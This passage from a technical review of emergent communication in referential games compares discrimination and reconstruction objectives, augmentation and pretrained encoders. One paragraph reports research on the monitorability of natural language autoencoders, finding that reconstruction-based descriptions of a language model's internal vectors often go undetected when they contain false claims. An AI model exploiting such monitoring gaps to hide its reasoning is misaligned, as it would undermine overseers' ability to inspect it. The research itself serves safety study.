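Both kinds of code require the sender and receiver to apply the same rule, but agents can win some games without fully agreeing on what signals mean. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports that, in a different coordination task, some pairs of agents earned the maximum reward with close to the fewest possible signals, although their score for interpreting signals the same way averaged around 50%.

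### Discrimination and reconstruction

If agents can win the game by hashing, the problem may be the objective rather than the agents. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, compared the guessing game, which they call discrimination, with a reconstruction game, where the receiver has no candidates and must produce the target from the message. *CtD* (2026) describes these two as the most common setups in the field. Ben Zion and colleagues asked whether an optimal code in each game must group similar inputs together. Their sender sees only the target, so their theory covers hash codes but not comparison codes.

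Let $m = S(x)$ be the message that the sender $S$ emits for input $x$. In the discrimination game the receiver $R$ gives each of $d$ candidates a probability, and $t$ is the target's position. In the reconstruction game it outputs a point in the same space as the inputs. The two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{disc}} = -\log P\big(R(m, x_1, \dots, x_d) = t\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{rec}} = \lVert R(m) - x \rVert^2.$$

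The discrimination loss is small when the receiver gives the target a high probability. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the receiver's output and the target, so an output close to the target gives a smaller loss than one far from it.

There are usually fewer messages than inputs, so each message has to cover a set of inputs. Ben Zion and colleagues call a protocol semantically consistent if the inputs that share a message are closer to one another, on average, than random inputs are. Their formal definition is

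$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\operatorname{Var}[X \mid S(X)=m]\big] < \operatorname{Var}[X],$$

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The left side is the variance that remains once one knows the message. They derive this from a condition on pairs of inputs, but the two versions match exactly only when all messages are equally common, because a random pair that shares a message is more likely to share a common one.

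One of their proofs uses an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are the twelve integers from −6 to 6, excluding zero, all equally likely, and there are six messages. Their code gives each number and its opposite the same message, so 1 and −1 share a message, as do 2 and −2. The table compares this with a more natural code that pairs neighbours, such as 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and −1 with −2.

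| Code | Games won with two candidates | Average variance within a message | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 91.7% | 15.17 | 15.17 |
| Neighbours | 91.7% | 0.25 | 15.17 |

The codes are equally good for discrimination, but the opposites code is useless for reconstruction. Every message covers a number and its negative, so the receiver's best output is always 0.

The general proof for reconstruction starts from the same fact. The output that minimises expected squared distance is the mean of all the inputs that share the message. With that receiver in place, the average loss becomes

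$$\sum_m P(m)\, \operatorname{Var}[X \mid S(X)=m],$$

which is the left side of the definition of consistency. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the variance within messages, and if any available code is consistent, every optimal one is.

This is also the objective of k-means clustering, a method for sorting points into $k$ groups. K-means alternates between assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Agents in the reconstruction game do the same if they take turns learning. When the receiver is frozen, the best sender chooses the message whose output is closest to the input. When the sender is frozen, the best receiver outputs the mean of the inputs that share a message, so each message corresponds to a cluster.

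In the discrimination game, the best receiver rules out every candidate that would have received a different message and divides its probability evenly among the rest. If $b$ distractors share the target's message, the loss is $\log(1+b)$. The average is

$$\sum_m P(m)\; \mathbb{E}\log\big(1 + \text{Binomial}(d-1, P(m))\big),$$

and with two candidates, minimising it is the same as minimising $\sum_m P(m)^2$. As in the hash formula, only the frequency of each message matters. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that this loss is convex, and therefore lowest when all messages are equally common. Any sender that uses the whole set of messages equally often is optimal, even if it assigned them to inputs by lottery, so long as it keeps to the assignment afterwards.

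The theorem shows only that an optimal discrimination code can be inconsistent, which doesn't mean it usually will be. By definition, the variance within messages can't exceed the total variance, and the two are equal only if every message has the same mean input. The twelve numbers can be sorted into six pairs in 10,395 ways. All of these codes are optimal for discrimination, and all except the opposites code count as semantically consistent. A random pairing explains 5/11 of the variance on average, purely because the groups are small. Semantic consistency is therefore a very weak criterion, and it is more useful to measure how far a code beats a random assignment.

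### When the distractors have different labels

Ben Zion and colleagues also analysed three variants of the discrimination game. In the "global" variant, the receiver has to pick the target from the entire dataset, and an optimal code maximises the mutual information between inputs and messages, which is how much the message reduces uncertainty about the input. If the sender always gives the same input the same message, mutual information equals the entropy of the messages, so it is again highest when all messages are equally common, whatever they stand for.

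In the "supervised" variant the distractors never share the target's label. With two candidates and equally common labels $y$, an optimal sender minimises

$$\sum_m P(m)^2 - \sum_m \sum_y P(m, y)^2.$$

The first term favours equally common messages, and the second favours messages that each cover a single label. An optimal code only needs to identify the label and can ignore differences between objects that share it. Giving every distractor the target's label instead rewards the sender for spreading the members of a class over different messages, so the messages carry little information about the class. In the "classification" variant, the receiver sees one candidate per class and has to find another member of the target's class. The best code for this task maximises mutual information with the labels.

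The supervised result complicates the link to the 2018 experiment. Ben Zion and colleagues write that their theory supports earlier findings such as the success of discrimination agents on random noise. But Bouchacourt and Baroni used the supervised variant, always drawing the two pictures from different concepts. If the sender had seen only the target, the formula above would favour keeping all pictures of a concept under one symbol, although with 100 symbols for 463 concepts it would not matter which concepts had to share. The actual sender saw both pictures, so it could compare them instead of grouping pictures by concept. The theorem also does not cover inputs outside the dataset. An arbitrary lookup table for photographs would be optimal on them but useless on noise, so success on noise needs a rule that both agents can apply to new inputs.

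Networks may also favour some codes over others that work equally well. Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, trained agents on computer-generated pictures, each showing one object that varied in shape, size, colour and position. A category was a combination of these properties, such as a large red cube at the top left. Pictures within a category still differed in details such as background shade and lighting. In one condition, both agents saw the same target picture and the distractor came from another category, so the agents could win equally well by describing the category or the details of the image. With enough training, the agents reliably shifted from details to categories, although the researchers had expected them to settle on the details. The shift was much weaker when the distractor was a random picture from any category.

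This is good evidence against expecting the worst case in practice, at least when the distractors hint at the categories. However, Bernard and colleagues' "high-level" categories were simple. A program can compute colour and position without recognising an object, so these categories are closer to pixels than "dog" or "chair" would be.

### Distances between messages

Semantic consistency treats messages as unrelated labels. A code could satisfy it and still give two nearly identical messages completely different meanings, which would make it unlike a language in which similar phrases often have related senses. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which requires that inputs with similar messages also be closer than average:

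$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 \,\big|\, \lVert S(x_1)-S(x_2)\rVert \le \varepsilon\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2\big].$$

The condition must hold for every positive $\varepsilon$ up to a chosen threshold, which must be at least the smallest distance between two messages. For messages made of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, one can measure distance by counting the positions where they differ.

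This analysis drops the assumption that the receiver can compute any function. It requires the receiver to be "simple", so that a small change in the message changes its output only slightly, and "non-degenerate", so that its worst loss is at most a quarter of the average loss from always giving the same answer. For reconstruction, close messages must then come from close inputs, because a simple receiver turns close messages into close outputs and each output is close to its own input. Discrimination does not guarantee this, and the opposites code is again the counterexample.

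Their test of this property was inconclusive. They divided ten symbols into five pairs and allowed each message to use only one pair, which gave five clusters of 16 similar messages. On a dataset of simple shapes, the variance within clusters was 4.4% below a random baseline for reconstruction and 2.9% below for discrimination. On handwritten digits, discrimination had the larger reduction, at 9.2% compared with 6.8% for reconstruction. They suggest that the clusters may have been too large.

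### Shapes and handwritten digits

The main experiments used the same two datasets. Shapes contains computer-generated pictures of one object each, with random shape, colour, position, size and rotation. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits. Each message was four symbols long, drawn from a vocabulary of ten, so 10,000 messages were possible. In the discrimination game the receiver chose among 41 candidates, so a random guess would be right 2.4% of the time. To score the reconstruction agents on the same test, Ben Zion and colleagues counted the candidate closest to the receiver's output as its choice.

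They measured consistency by the average variance within a message. This variance falls automatically as a sender uses more messages, so they compared each code with a random baseline that kept the number of images per message but shuffled which images were assigned to each message. The table gives averages over five training runs for Shapes and three for MNIST. The last column is computed from the two before it.

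| Data and training game | Distinct messages | Games won | Variance within messages | Random baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| MNIST, discrimination | 402 | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| MNIST, supervised discrimination | 287 | 87% | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

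Reconstruction produced the more consistent codes on both datasets, as the theory predicts. On Shapes it did so while winning only about half as many games, which shows that greater task success does not guarantee more consistent codes. The discrimination codes still beat the shuffled baseline every time, by 18 to 31%, so they were not arbitrary. Among the five discrimination runs on Shapes, those that won more games tended to have lower variance within messages (correlation −0.80), although five runs are very few.

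The encoder may be part of the reason. Ben Zion and colleagues first trained an ordinary autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it), then froze its encoder and used it in both games. The discrimination agents therefore started with vectors that reconstruction training had already organised.

The discrimination agents were also far from the optimum that the theorem describes. If they had used 10,000 messages equally often, then by the hash formula they would have won 99.8% of their games, and the 5,440 MNIST validation images would have produced about 4,200 distinct messages. They used only 402, fewer than the reconstruction agents, even though in theory discrimination agents benefit from spreading their messages as widely as possible. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work, noting that limited architectures and the difficulty of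 training with discrete symbols could both affect the code.

Other measures of structure gave mixed results. Topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among inputs and distances among messages, was 0.34 for reconstruction and 0.09 for discrimination on Shapes, but nearly equal on MNIST (0.37 and 0.36). Discrimination scored better on Shapes in two further measures of whether individual symbols or positions correspond to shape or colour.

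### Close in which space?

The discrimination theorem assumes a receiver that can compute any function, which no real network can. Ben Zion and colleagues examine two more realistic receivers in an appendix. One scores each candidate without seeing the others. The other compares vectors for the message and the candidate by cosine similarity, as real implementations often do. Arbitrary codes remain optimal for both if the receiver's encoders are unrestricted. They add that a limited encoder might be unable to give unrelated inputs the same vector while keeping similar inputs apart, in which case discrimination could favour consistent codes. This would fit their results, where the discrimination codes beat the baseline.

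The assumption about distance is a bigger problem for anyone who wants messages to encode concepts. "Similar" in the definition means close in the input space, and for an image that space may be the pixels. Suppose four pictures show a white dog, a black dog, a white chair and a black chair, and each is represented by two numbers, 10 or −10 for brightness and 1 or −1 for shape. The total variance is 101. A two-message code for brightness leaves a variance of 1 within messages, while a code for dog versus chair leaves 100. Both codes are semantically consistent, but training for reconstruction strongly favors the brightness code. The 11-digit hash would also pass the test on most data, because each digit reveals a little about where the input lies.

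Ben Zion and colleagues state this assumption. They suggest in a footnote that pretrained embeddings may be a better basis for distance than raw pixels, and they list other distance measures as future work. In the experiments they computed the variance within messages from the frozen encoder's vectors, since pixel distances "might be uninformative". But that encoder had been trained to reconstruct pixels, and the reconstruction agents were still trained on pixel error. Relying on pixels does little harm on MNIST, because two images of a 7 usually have ink in the same places. But a photograph of a dog on grass may share more pixels with a photograph of a cow on grass than with one of a dog on a sofa.

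Their MNIST results show that how consistent messages are and how well they match concepts can diverge. They also measured purity, using the ten digits as categories. Supervised discrimination improved purity the most over its baseline but reduced variance the least. Its messages identified digits well but grouped images that were relatively far apart. The reconstruction code was almost perfectly pure, but it used about one message for every two images, and purity rises as groups shrink.

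The same concern about reconstruction arises when single networks learn from unlabelled images. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* that penalising errors in the input space leads a network to learn whatever explains most of the variance, which for images can mean textures and local detail at the expense of the overall content. They compared reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures. For linear models, they proved that joint embedding is preferable when the irrelevant features are large, because it places weaker requirements on how the copies are altered, and reconstruction is preferable when they are small. In their experiments on images, joint-embedding methods coped better with severe corruption. Joint embedding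 resembles a discrimination game in which the two agents see different versions of the target, so the advantage of reconstruction over discrimination probably depends on the data.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a related weakness in a system whose messages are English sentences. The system is trained on a reconstruction game in which one network describes a vector taken from inside a language model and a second network rebuilds the vector from the description. Denamganaï tested descriptions in pairs, and the one whose reconstruction was closer to the original vector won. The true description beat descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

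In one example, the false copy changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Such edits increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A change of wording therefore affected the judge more than a false claim did. Denamganaï argues that reconstruction never requires a message to rule anything out, so a detail that barely moves the rebuilt vector has little effect on the loss, however much it matters to a reader. The result comes from one trained system and 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, 47 to 73%, includes chance.

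## Showing the sender and receiver different views of an image

Dessì and colleagues used the same discrimination game, but trained some pairs of agents on identical copies of the target and others on altered copies. A program cropped, recoloured and blurred each altered copy at random, so the sender and receiver almost never saw the same pixels. The pairs trained on identical copies won more games, but they could also play on random noise. The pairs trained on altered copies could not, and their symbols matched kinds of object more closely.

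### A larger game, learned from pixels

Most earlier studies with photographs used pretrained encoders, but Dessì and colleagues started from random weights. Each agent used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, trained only on the game. In some runs the sender and receiver had separate encoders, and in others they shared one.

The training set contained 1.3 million ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories, but the agents never received the labels. The sender saw only the target and chose one of 2,048 symbols. The researchers made the vocabulary more than twice the number of categories to avoid hinting at how many symbols to use. The receiver compared its learned vector for the chosen symbol with its vectors for 128 candidates (the target and 127 random distractors) and picked the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. Training used Gumbel-Softmax, and at test time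 the sender emitted its highest-scoring symbol.

Because the sender never saw the distractors, it could use a hash code but not a comparison code.

### Why different views should help

Data augmentation means altering training images at random. Dessì and colleagues cropped images and enlarged the cropped part, shifted the colours, and blurred them. A code that depends on the exact brightness of one patch should fail, because the sender and receiver compute different values from their copies of the target. If the alterations flip each digit of the previous section's 11-digit hash code one time in ten, the sender's and receiver's strings for the target match in only $0.9^{11}$, or 31%, of rounds. If they flip each digit one time in five, the strings match in 9% of rounds. A dog is usually still recognisable in both copies, so a code for dogs would still work.

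Researchers had given the two agents different pictures before. The different-image game of Lazaridou and colleagues required photographs that had already been sorted by concept. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), by Lazaridou and three co-authors, later used computer-generated scenes. In one version of its game, the agents used 1,068 messages for 3,000 training objects. When the researchers gave the agents different viewpoints, so that an object's location was no longer a reliable cue, the agents used only eight messages, which mainly described colour. Different views rule out only the cues that differ between them, and an object's colour stays much the same when the camera moves.

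Dessì and colleagues argued that neither method would scale to large collections of natural images, since one needs labels and the other needs synthetic objects, whereas augmentation needs only the photographs.

### The parallel with contrastive learning

They took the idea from contrastive learning, a form of the joint embedding described in the previous section. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each of $N$ pictures and trains a network to match them up. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors for two copies of the same picture, the loss is

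$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a temperature, and the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ copies. The loss is small when a copy is much closer to its partner than to anything else.

The picture game's loss has the same form, with the receiver's vector for the symbol in place of $z_i$ and the candidates' vectors in place of the others. The main differences are that SimCLR compares continuous vectors instead of passing a single symbol, and that it uses one network to process both copies. SimCLR therefore needs different views, because any network would produce identical vectors for two identical pictures and could match them without learning anything. In the game, the sender has to compress the picture into one symbol, so the agents must learn something even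 from identical copies. Dessì and colleagues conjectured that augmentation would still help, by making low-level codes harder to use.

Chen and colleagues had already found a counterpart of the degenerate code in contrastive learning. When they altered images in only one way, their network could match copies of the same image almost perfectly, but its vectors were poor at distinguishing categories. They suspected that the network was relying on colour, because two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell images apart. Recolouring the copies weakens this shortcut. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its vectors. Accuracy rose from 59.6% with the weakest colour distortion to 63.2% at full strength, and to 64.5% with added blur. For a network trained with labels, the same changes lowered accuracy from 77.0%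 to 75.4%. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) gives the same reason for strong augmentation, which is that a network can satisfy the objective by encoding only low-level statistics if two views share them.

### Results on photographs and on noise

Dessì and colleagues gave the trained agents three tests. The first used about 50,000 new photographs from the 1,000 training categories, the second used photographs from 80 categories missing from the training set, and the third was the pixel-noise test. The 80 new categories, such as eucalyptus, yellowtail and drawer, belonged to broadly familiar domains like plants, fish and furniture. As a baseline, the researchers derived symbols from SimCLR by using the position of the largest number in one of its layers.

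The table gives the percentage of games won in Dessì and colleagues' main experiment. Chance is 0.8%, and none of these tests altered the images.

| Training | Encoders | Familiar categories | New categories | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Separate | 91.2 | 90.8 | 43.4 |
| Identical copies | Shared | 92.8 | 92.7 | 84.7 |
| Different views | Separate | 81.5 | 72.0 | 0.8 |
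| Different views | Shared | 82.2 | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| SimCLR, converted to symbols | Shared | 56.9 | 47.4 | 0.8 |

The agents trained on identical copies, which could communicate about noise, won about 10 percentage points more of their games on familiar categories than those trained on different views, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked them. Testing on new categories, which researchers often do to catch systems that have merely memorised their training data, would have made them look even better. They lost at most 0.4 points on new categories, while the agents trained on different views lost 8.5 to 9.5. A code that makes little use of categories loses little when the categories change, whereas symbols fitted to familiar kinds of object will fit other kinds less well.

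Sharing an encoder made little difference on photographs but nearly doubled success on noise, likely because a shared encoder gives both agents the same vector for any picture. Separate encoders produce similar vectors only to the extent that training has aligned them, and that training used only photographs.

Dessì and colleagues tentatively suggested that the agents trained on identical copies were referring to specific pixel intensities. The case for a low-level code is stronger here than in 2018, since this noise consisted of pixels and the encoders had no earlier training in recognising objects. For noise images, though, the agents probably used finer detail than overall brightness. Each noise image contains 150,528 random numbers, so its average varies from image to image with a standard deviation of only about 0.003, compared with 1 for a single number.

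The researchers repeated only the setup with different views and separate encoders, using five random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 81.6% on familiar categories and from 0.8 to 1.0% on noise. The other game results come from single runs, so the exact gap between 43.4 and 84.7% is less certain. Agents trained in the repeated setup with 1, 31 or 63 distractors also scored close to chance on noise, although those trained with one distractor won only 7.3% of their 128-candidate games on photographs.

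Two further tests support the conclusion that the higher-scoring codes were worse. In the first, the researchers also applied the random alterations at test time. The win rate of agents trained on identical copies fell from 91.2% to 1.9% with separate encoders, and from 92.8% to 0.9% with a shared one. Agents trained on different views still won 65.6% and 64.4% of games, respectively. This is more direct evidence than the noise test that the codes learned from identical copies depended on exact pixels, because the altered photographs still contained their objects.

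The researchers then froze the sender's encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output to identify the 1,000 categories, a kind of check the 2018 study lacked. When the sender and receiver had trained on identical copies, the classifier was right less than 5% of the time. When they had trained on different views, it was right 59.0% of the time with separate encoders and 60.2% with a shared one, close to SimCLR's 60.6%. A network trained on the labels reached 76.5%. Little category information was easy to extract from the encoders trained on identical copies, but they may have kept some, since guessing would score 0.1% and a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

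### How well the symbols matched categories

Agents can fail on noise and still use symbols that mean nothing to a person. Dessì and colleagues therefore compared each sender's symbols with the ImageNet labels, using two scores. The first is normalised mutual information,

$$\text{nMI} = \frac{I(S;Y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(S)+H(Y)\right)},$$

where $S$ is the symbol and $Y$ the label. The top line is how much knowing the symbol reduces uncertainty about the label, and $H$ is the uncertainty about each one to begin with. The score runs from 0 to 1.

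The second score gives partial credit for grouping similar categories. WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, in which a dog is a canine and a canine is a carnivore. If two categories are $d$ steps apart in this hierarchy, their similarity is $1/(1+d)$. The WordNet score is the average similarity over all pairs of images that share a symbol, so using one symbol for cats and dogs lowers the score less than using one for cats and skyscrapers.

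| System | nMI, familiar | WordNet, familiar | nMI, new | WordNet, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, separate encoders | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Identical copies, shared encoder | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Different views, separate encoders | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Different views, shared encoder | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| SimCLR vectors grouped by k-means | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

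Scores marked "n.s." did not differ significantly from chance, so the agents that did best on noise showed no detectable link between symbols and categories. The agents trained on different views with separate encoders matched the labels about as well as k-means did, even though k-means is designed to form coherent groups.

The nMI figures are misleadingly high, for the same reason that purity is. If a sender assigned 2,048 symbols to 50,000 photographs at random, using each equally often, each symbol would cover about 24 photographs, nearly all from different categories. Knowing the symbol would still narrow the label from 1,000 possibilities to about 24, giving an nMI of about 0.51. A code that always identified the category would score about 0.95. The real senders used their symbols unevenly, which lowers the random figure somewhat, but 0.50 is still close to what an arbitrary code would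 score, and 0.58 is modestly better.

For agents trained on different views, raising the vocabulary from 512 to 2,048 symbols raised nMI from 0.48 to 0.58. By the same calculation, the random figure rises from about 0.36 to 0.51, so the excess over chance shrank. The WordNet score does not automatically rise with vocabulary size, and it went from 0.12 to 0.18, so the larger vocabulary did group together categories that were more similar. WordNet scores for new and familiar categories are hard to compare, because two random pictures are more likely to share a category when there are only 80.

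Dessì and colleagues took the nine symbols used most by the sender trained on different views and looked at random photographs for each to see what it denoted. One symbol went with birds on branches and another with dogs indoors. Others covered things that glow in the dark and man-made objects with simple flat shapes. Some overlapped, such as one for living things in the grass and another for mammals in the grass. In the new categories, three of these symbols were again used for birds in trees, glowing objects and flat shapes.

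These groups are much easier to describe than the cabin and telephone of 2018, though researchers based the descriptions on samples. The groups may also be less conceptual than they sound. A program could find many "things that glow in the dark" by detecting a bright patch on a dark background, and that contrast often survives cropping and recolouring.

Label-based scores have the opposite weakness. "Birds on branches" is not an ImageNet category, so a symbol with that meaning gets no credit for the branches. For this reason, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, object to measures that depend on a fixed list of human concepts. They instead train an image generator to redraw each picture from its message, then compare the result with the original. On one similarity measure, random messages scored 0.02, messages from a referential game 0.25, and human captions 0.44. The game's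 messages carried visual content, but a redrawn picture can resemble the original in layout or colour as well as in subject.

### Why matching views might produce categories

It is not obvious why augmentation should lead agents to group different dogs together. The receiver has to find one particular picture, and a symbol for "dog" makes this harder when another dog is among the distractors.

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation for contrastive learning that may also apply to a sender and receiver shown different views of an image. Strong cropping can make views of different objects nearly identical, such as close-ups of the tyres of two cars. Training pulls the vector for each tyre towards the vectors for other views of the same car. Since the two tyres look alike, their vectors are similar, so the two cars end up close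 together. Crops of cars and pens seldom look alike, so cars and pens stay apart. If the augmentation is too weak, members of a category have no views in common, and if it is too strong, different categories begin to overlap.

Zhang and colleagues also built a counterexample in which the network matches every pair perfectly and spreads its vectors evenly, but a classifier using those vectors does no better than guessing. Optimising the contrastive objective therefore does not guarantee useful categories, which depend on how the researchers choose the views.

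Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) later questioned how much alteration is necessary in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained image networks with DINOv2, a more recent method that also matches different views, but removed the recolouring, blurring and random resizing, leaving only crops and masked patches. With a large enough training set, the network still reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet classification. They concluded that augmentation helps mainly by making the training data larger and more varied, and less by forcing the network to ignore colour or scale.

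This weakens the case that recolouring is essential, at least at scale. The crops still differed, so it does not suggest that agents could do without different views. Dessì and colleagues applied all three alterations together, so their comparison can't show which one changed the code, or whether extra variety in the data contributed to the change.

### Agents that gained nothing from augmentation

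The informed sender, which had failed the 2021 noise test even without augmentation, was an exception to the pattern. Augmentation lowered its accuracy on familiar photographs from 31.2% to 27.7% and raised its score on noise from 0.8% to 3.6%. With about 49,000 noise images, sampling error is too small to explain that rise, but another random seed might have given a different result.

The low accuracy is also odd because this sender had more information than the senders that won over 80% of the time. It saw the distractors as well as the target, and could have matched those senders by ignoring the distractors. Dessì and colleagues suggested that augmentation might interfere with messages that compare several images.

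The pretrained encoder may be another reason augmentation did not help. Mahaut and colleagues connected agents through frozen pretrained encoders and let them exchange continuous vectors instead of symbols. Their agents were at chance on noise without augmentation. The agents got worse when the researchers added the augmentation procedure from the 2021 study. The table shows the percentage of games won on unaltered images by pairs with the same type of encoder.

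| Test | Trained without augmentation | Trained with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| New categories | 94.8 | 61.2 |
| All candidates from one category | 47.4 | 30.4 |

Mahaut and colleagues suggest that the pretrained encoders already discarded low-level detail, so augmentation added no benefit. It made the task harder, and the small trainable layers had little capacity to adapt.

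Other researchers have continued to use different views with pretrained encoders. *Emergent Communication with Attention* (2023) describes a game whose two agents see different pictures of the same types of item, in different positions, partly to avoid codes based on incidental image features. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) use separately altered views in every condition of a captioning game, where the listener accepts or rejects the speaker's proposed description. They alter the images only mildly, with a crop that keeps at least 80% of the picture and a possible left-right flip. Since the colours stay the same, Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that these views would do little on their own to prevent a code based on colour, so any protection would have to come mainly from the frozen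 encoders.

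## How the visual encoder and the task affect what the code carries

A pretrained encoder has already learned categories before the game starts, so a code that looks conceptual may result from that earlier training and not from the game. Mihai and Hare (2021) separated the two influences by running one game with three versions of the same convolutional network, VGG-16. The pretrained version had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and stayed frozen during the game. The random version was frozen with untrained weights. The learned version started from random weights and trained only on the game. The rest of the setup followed their 2019 game, with CIFAR-10 photographs and 127 distractors.

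They again measured the average rank the receiver gave to pictures of the target's class. In this study, they put it at about 60 for an almost perfect hash and 7.35 for a code that fully captures the class and still picks out the target.

The table gives the percentage of games won and, after the semicolon, the average rank of the target's class. Lower ranks mean more class information.

| What the agents saw in training | Pretrained, frozen | Random, frozen | Learned in the game |
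|---|---|---|---|
| The same picture | 90; 46.25 | 93; 51.65 | 94; 57.14 |
| Noise added to the sender's picture | 89; 46.39 | 94; 52.45 | 94; 57.33 |
| Sender's picture randomly rotated | 80; 42.90 | 80; 51.43 | 92; 55.80 |
| Both pictures altered independently | 48; 38.08 | 42; 47.94 | 72; 42.37 |

In the plain game, agents with the pretrained encoder conveyed the most class information, though even their rank of 46.25 is only about a quarter of the way from hashing to a full class code. Surprisingly, agents whose encoder was trained on the game conveyed less about the class than agents with an untrained encoder. An untrained convolutional network tends to give similar vectors to pictures with similar colours and textures, and pictures of the same class, such as ships, share some of these. Training on the game seems to have removed most of this accidental class information, presumably because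 the receiver gains nothing from confusing one ship with another.

Adding noise to the sender's photographs made almost no difference. Unlike the noise test, this kept the photographs underneath. Quarter-turn rotations helped a little, mostly with the pretrained encoder. Mihai and Hare point out that when only the sender's picture changes, the sender might learn to undo the change, which would let the agents keep their old code. Neither agent can easily undo random crops and colour changes applied separately to both pictures. Training with these changes improved the learned encoder's rank by almost 15 places, making it better than the pretrained encoder's rank in the plain game. The frozen encoders could not adapt to the altered pictures, and their success fell by about half.

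### A second task for the encoder

Mihai and Hare also tried to add class information by giving the encoder another job. They kept the noise and rotations on the sender's picture and asked one of the agents to report which way the picture had been turned. The idea came from earlier work on single networks, on the premise that a network has to recognise an object to know which way up it goes. (In outdoor photographs, though, a network could often guess from the position of the sky.)

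Agents that saw the same noisy, rotated pictures but had no second task are the right baseline. They won 90% of their games, with a rank of 55.80. When the sender also had to predict the rotation, success fell to 72% and the rank improved to 42.89. When the receiver had to predict it, success fell to 58% and the rank improved only to 48.75. Combining the sender's rotation task with independent alterations of both pictures gave the best rank in the study, 37.16, but the agents won only 53% of their games.

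More class information thus usually came with fewer wins. Mihai and Hare suggest that this may be unavoidable when messages have a fixed maximum length. But five symbols from a vocabulary of 100 allow billions of messages. One symbol could name any of the ten classes, and the other four would be far more than the agents need to tell 128 candidates apart. The limit therefore probably lies in training. Mihai and Hare themselves report that agents do well at the game when the encoder's features behave like hash codes, while the rotation task needs more structured features, so the two objectives pull the encoder's weights in different directions.

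One of their results also shows that the trade-off is not strict. They first trained an encoder by contrastive learning, without labels, and then let it keep learning during the game with the rotation task. Agents with this encoder won 84% of their games with a rank of 40.19, better on both measures than agents that started from random weights, which won 72% with a rank of 42.89.

A message that gave only the class would put the target among the receiver's top five choices about 36% of the time. The agents with the best rank reached 92%, so their messages carried much more than the class. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that the extra information could be attributes a person might mention, such as colour or pose, or a sturdier hash that survives cropping and recolouring. They suspect a mixture, and suggest that separating the two would require pictures with very detailed labels.

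### Codes for position and colour

Computer-generated scenes come with such labels because the designer chooses everything in them. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* used scenes of a single object on a floor. The object had one of five shapes and one of eight colours, and its position and the floor's colour varied. The encoders learned from the game alone, and the sender saw only the target.

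The researchers ran four versions of the game. Game A had 20 candidates and game B had two. Game C also had two, but the target object was in a different place in the receiver's picture than in the sender's. Game D was like C, but with the colours reduced to five to match the number of shapes. After training, they fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to the sender's vectors to see which properties the probes could recover. The last four columns give the probes' accuracy.

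| Game | Messages used | Games won (new scenes) | Position | Shape | Object colour | Floor colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,068 | 93.6% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 24.7% | 36.4% |
| B | 13 | 93.4% | 88.6% | 41.2% | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| C | 8 | 85.7% | 85.9% | 43.5% | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| D | 5 | 89.9% | 89.4% | 47.1% | 82.0% | 42.3% |
| Reported baseline for guessing | | 5% in A, 50% in the others | 20% | 20% | 12% | 33% |

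In game A, the first symbols of each message gave the object's horizontal position and the last ones its vertical position. Location is incidental to what the object is, though people playing similar games often describe it too. With only two candidates, the agents succeeded just as often, but they replaced this code with 13 messages that did not clearly match any of the scene's labelled properties. In game C, where position no longer helped, the agents relied mainly on colour.

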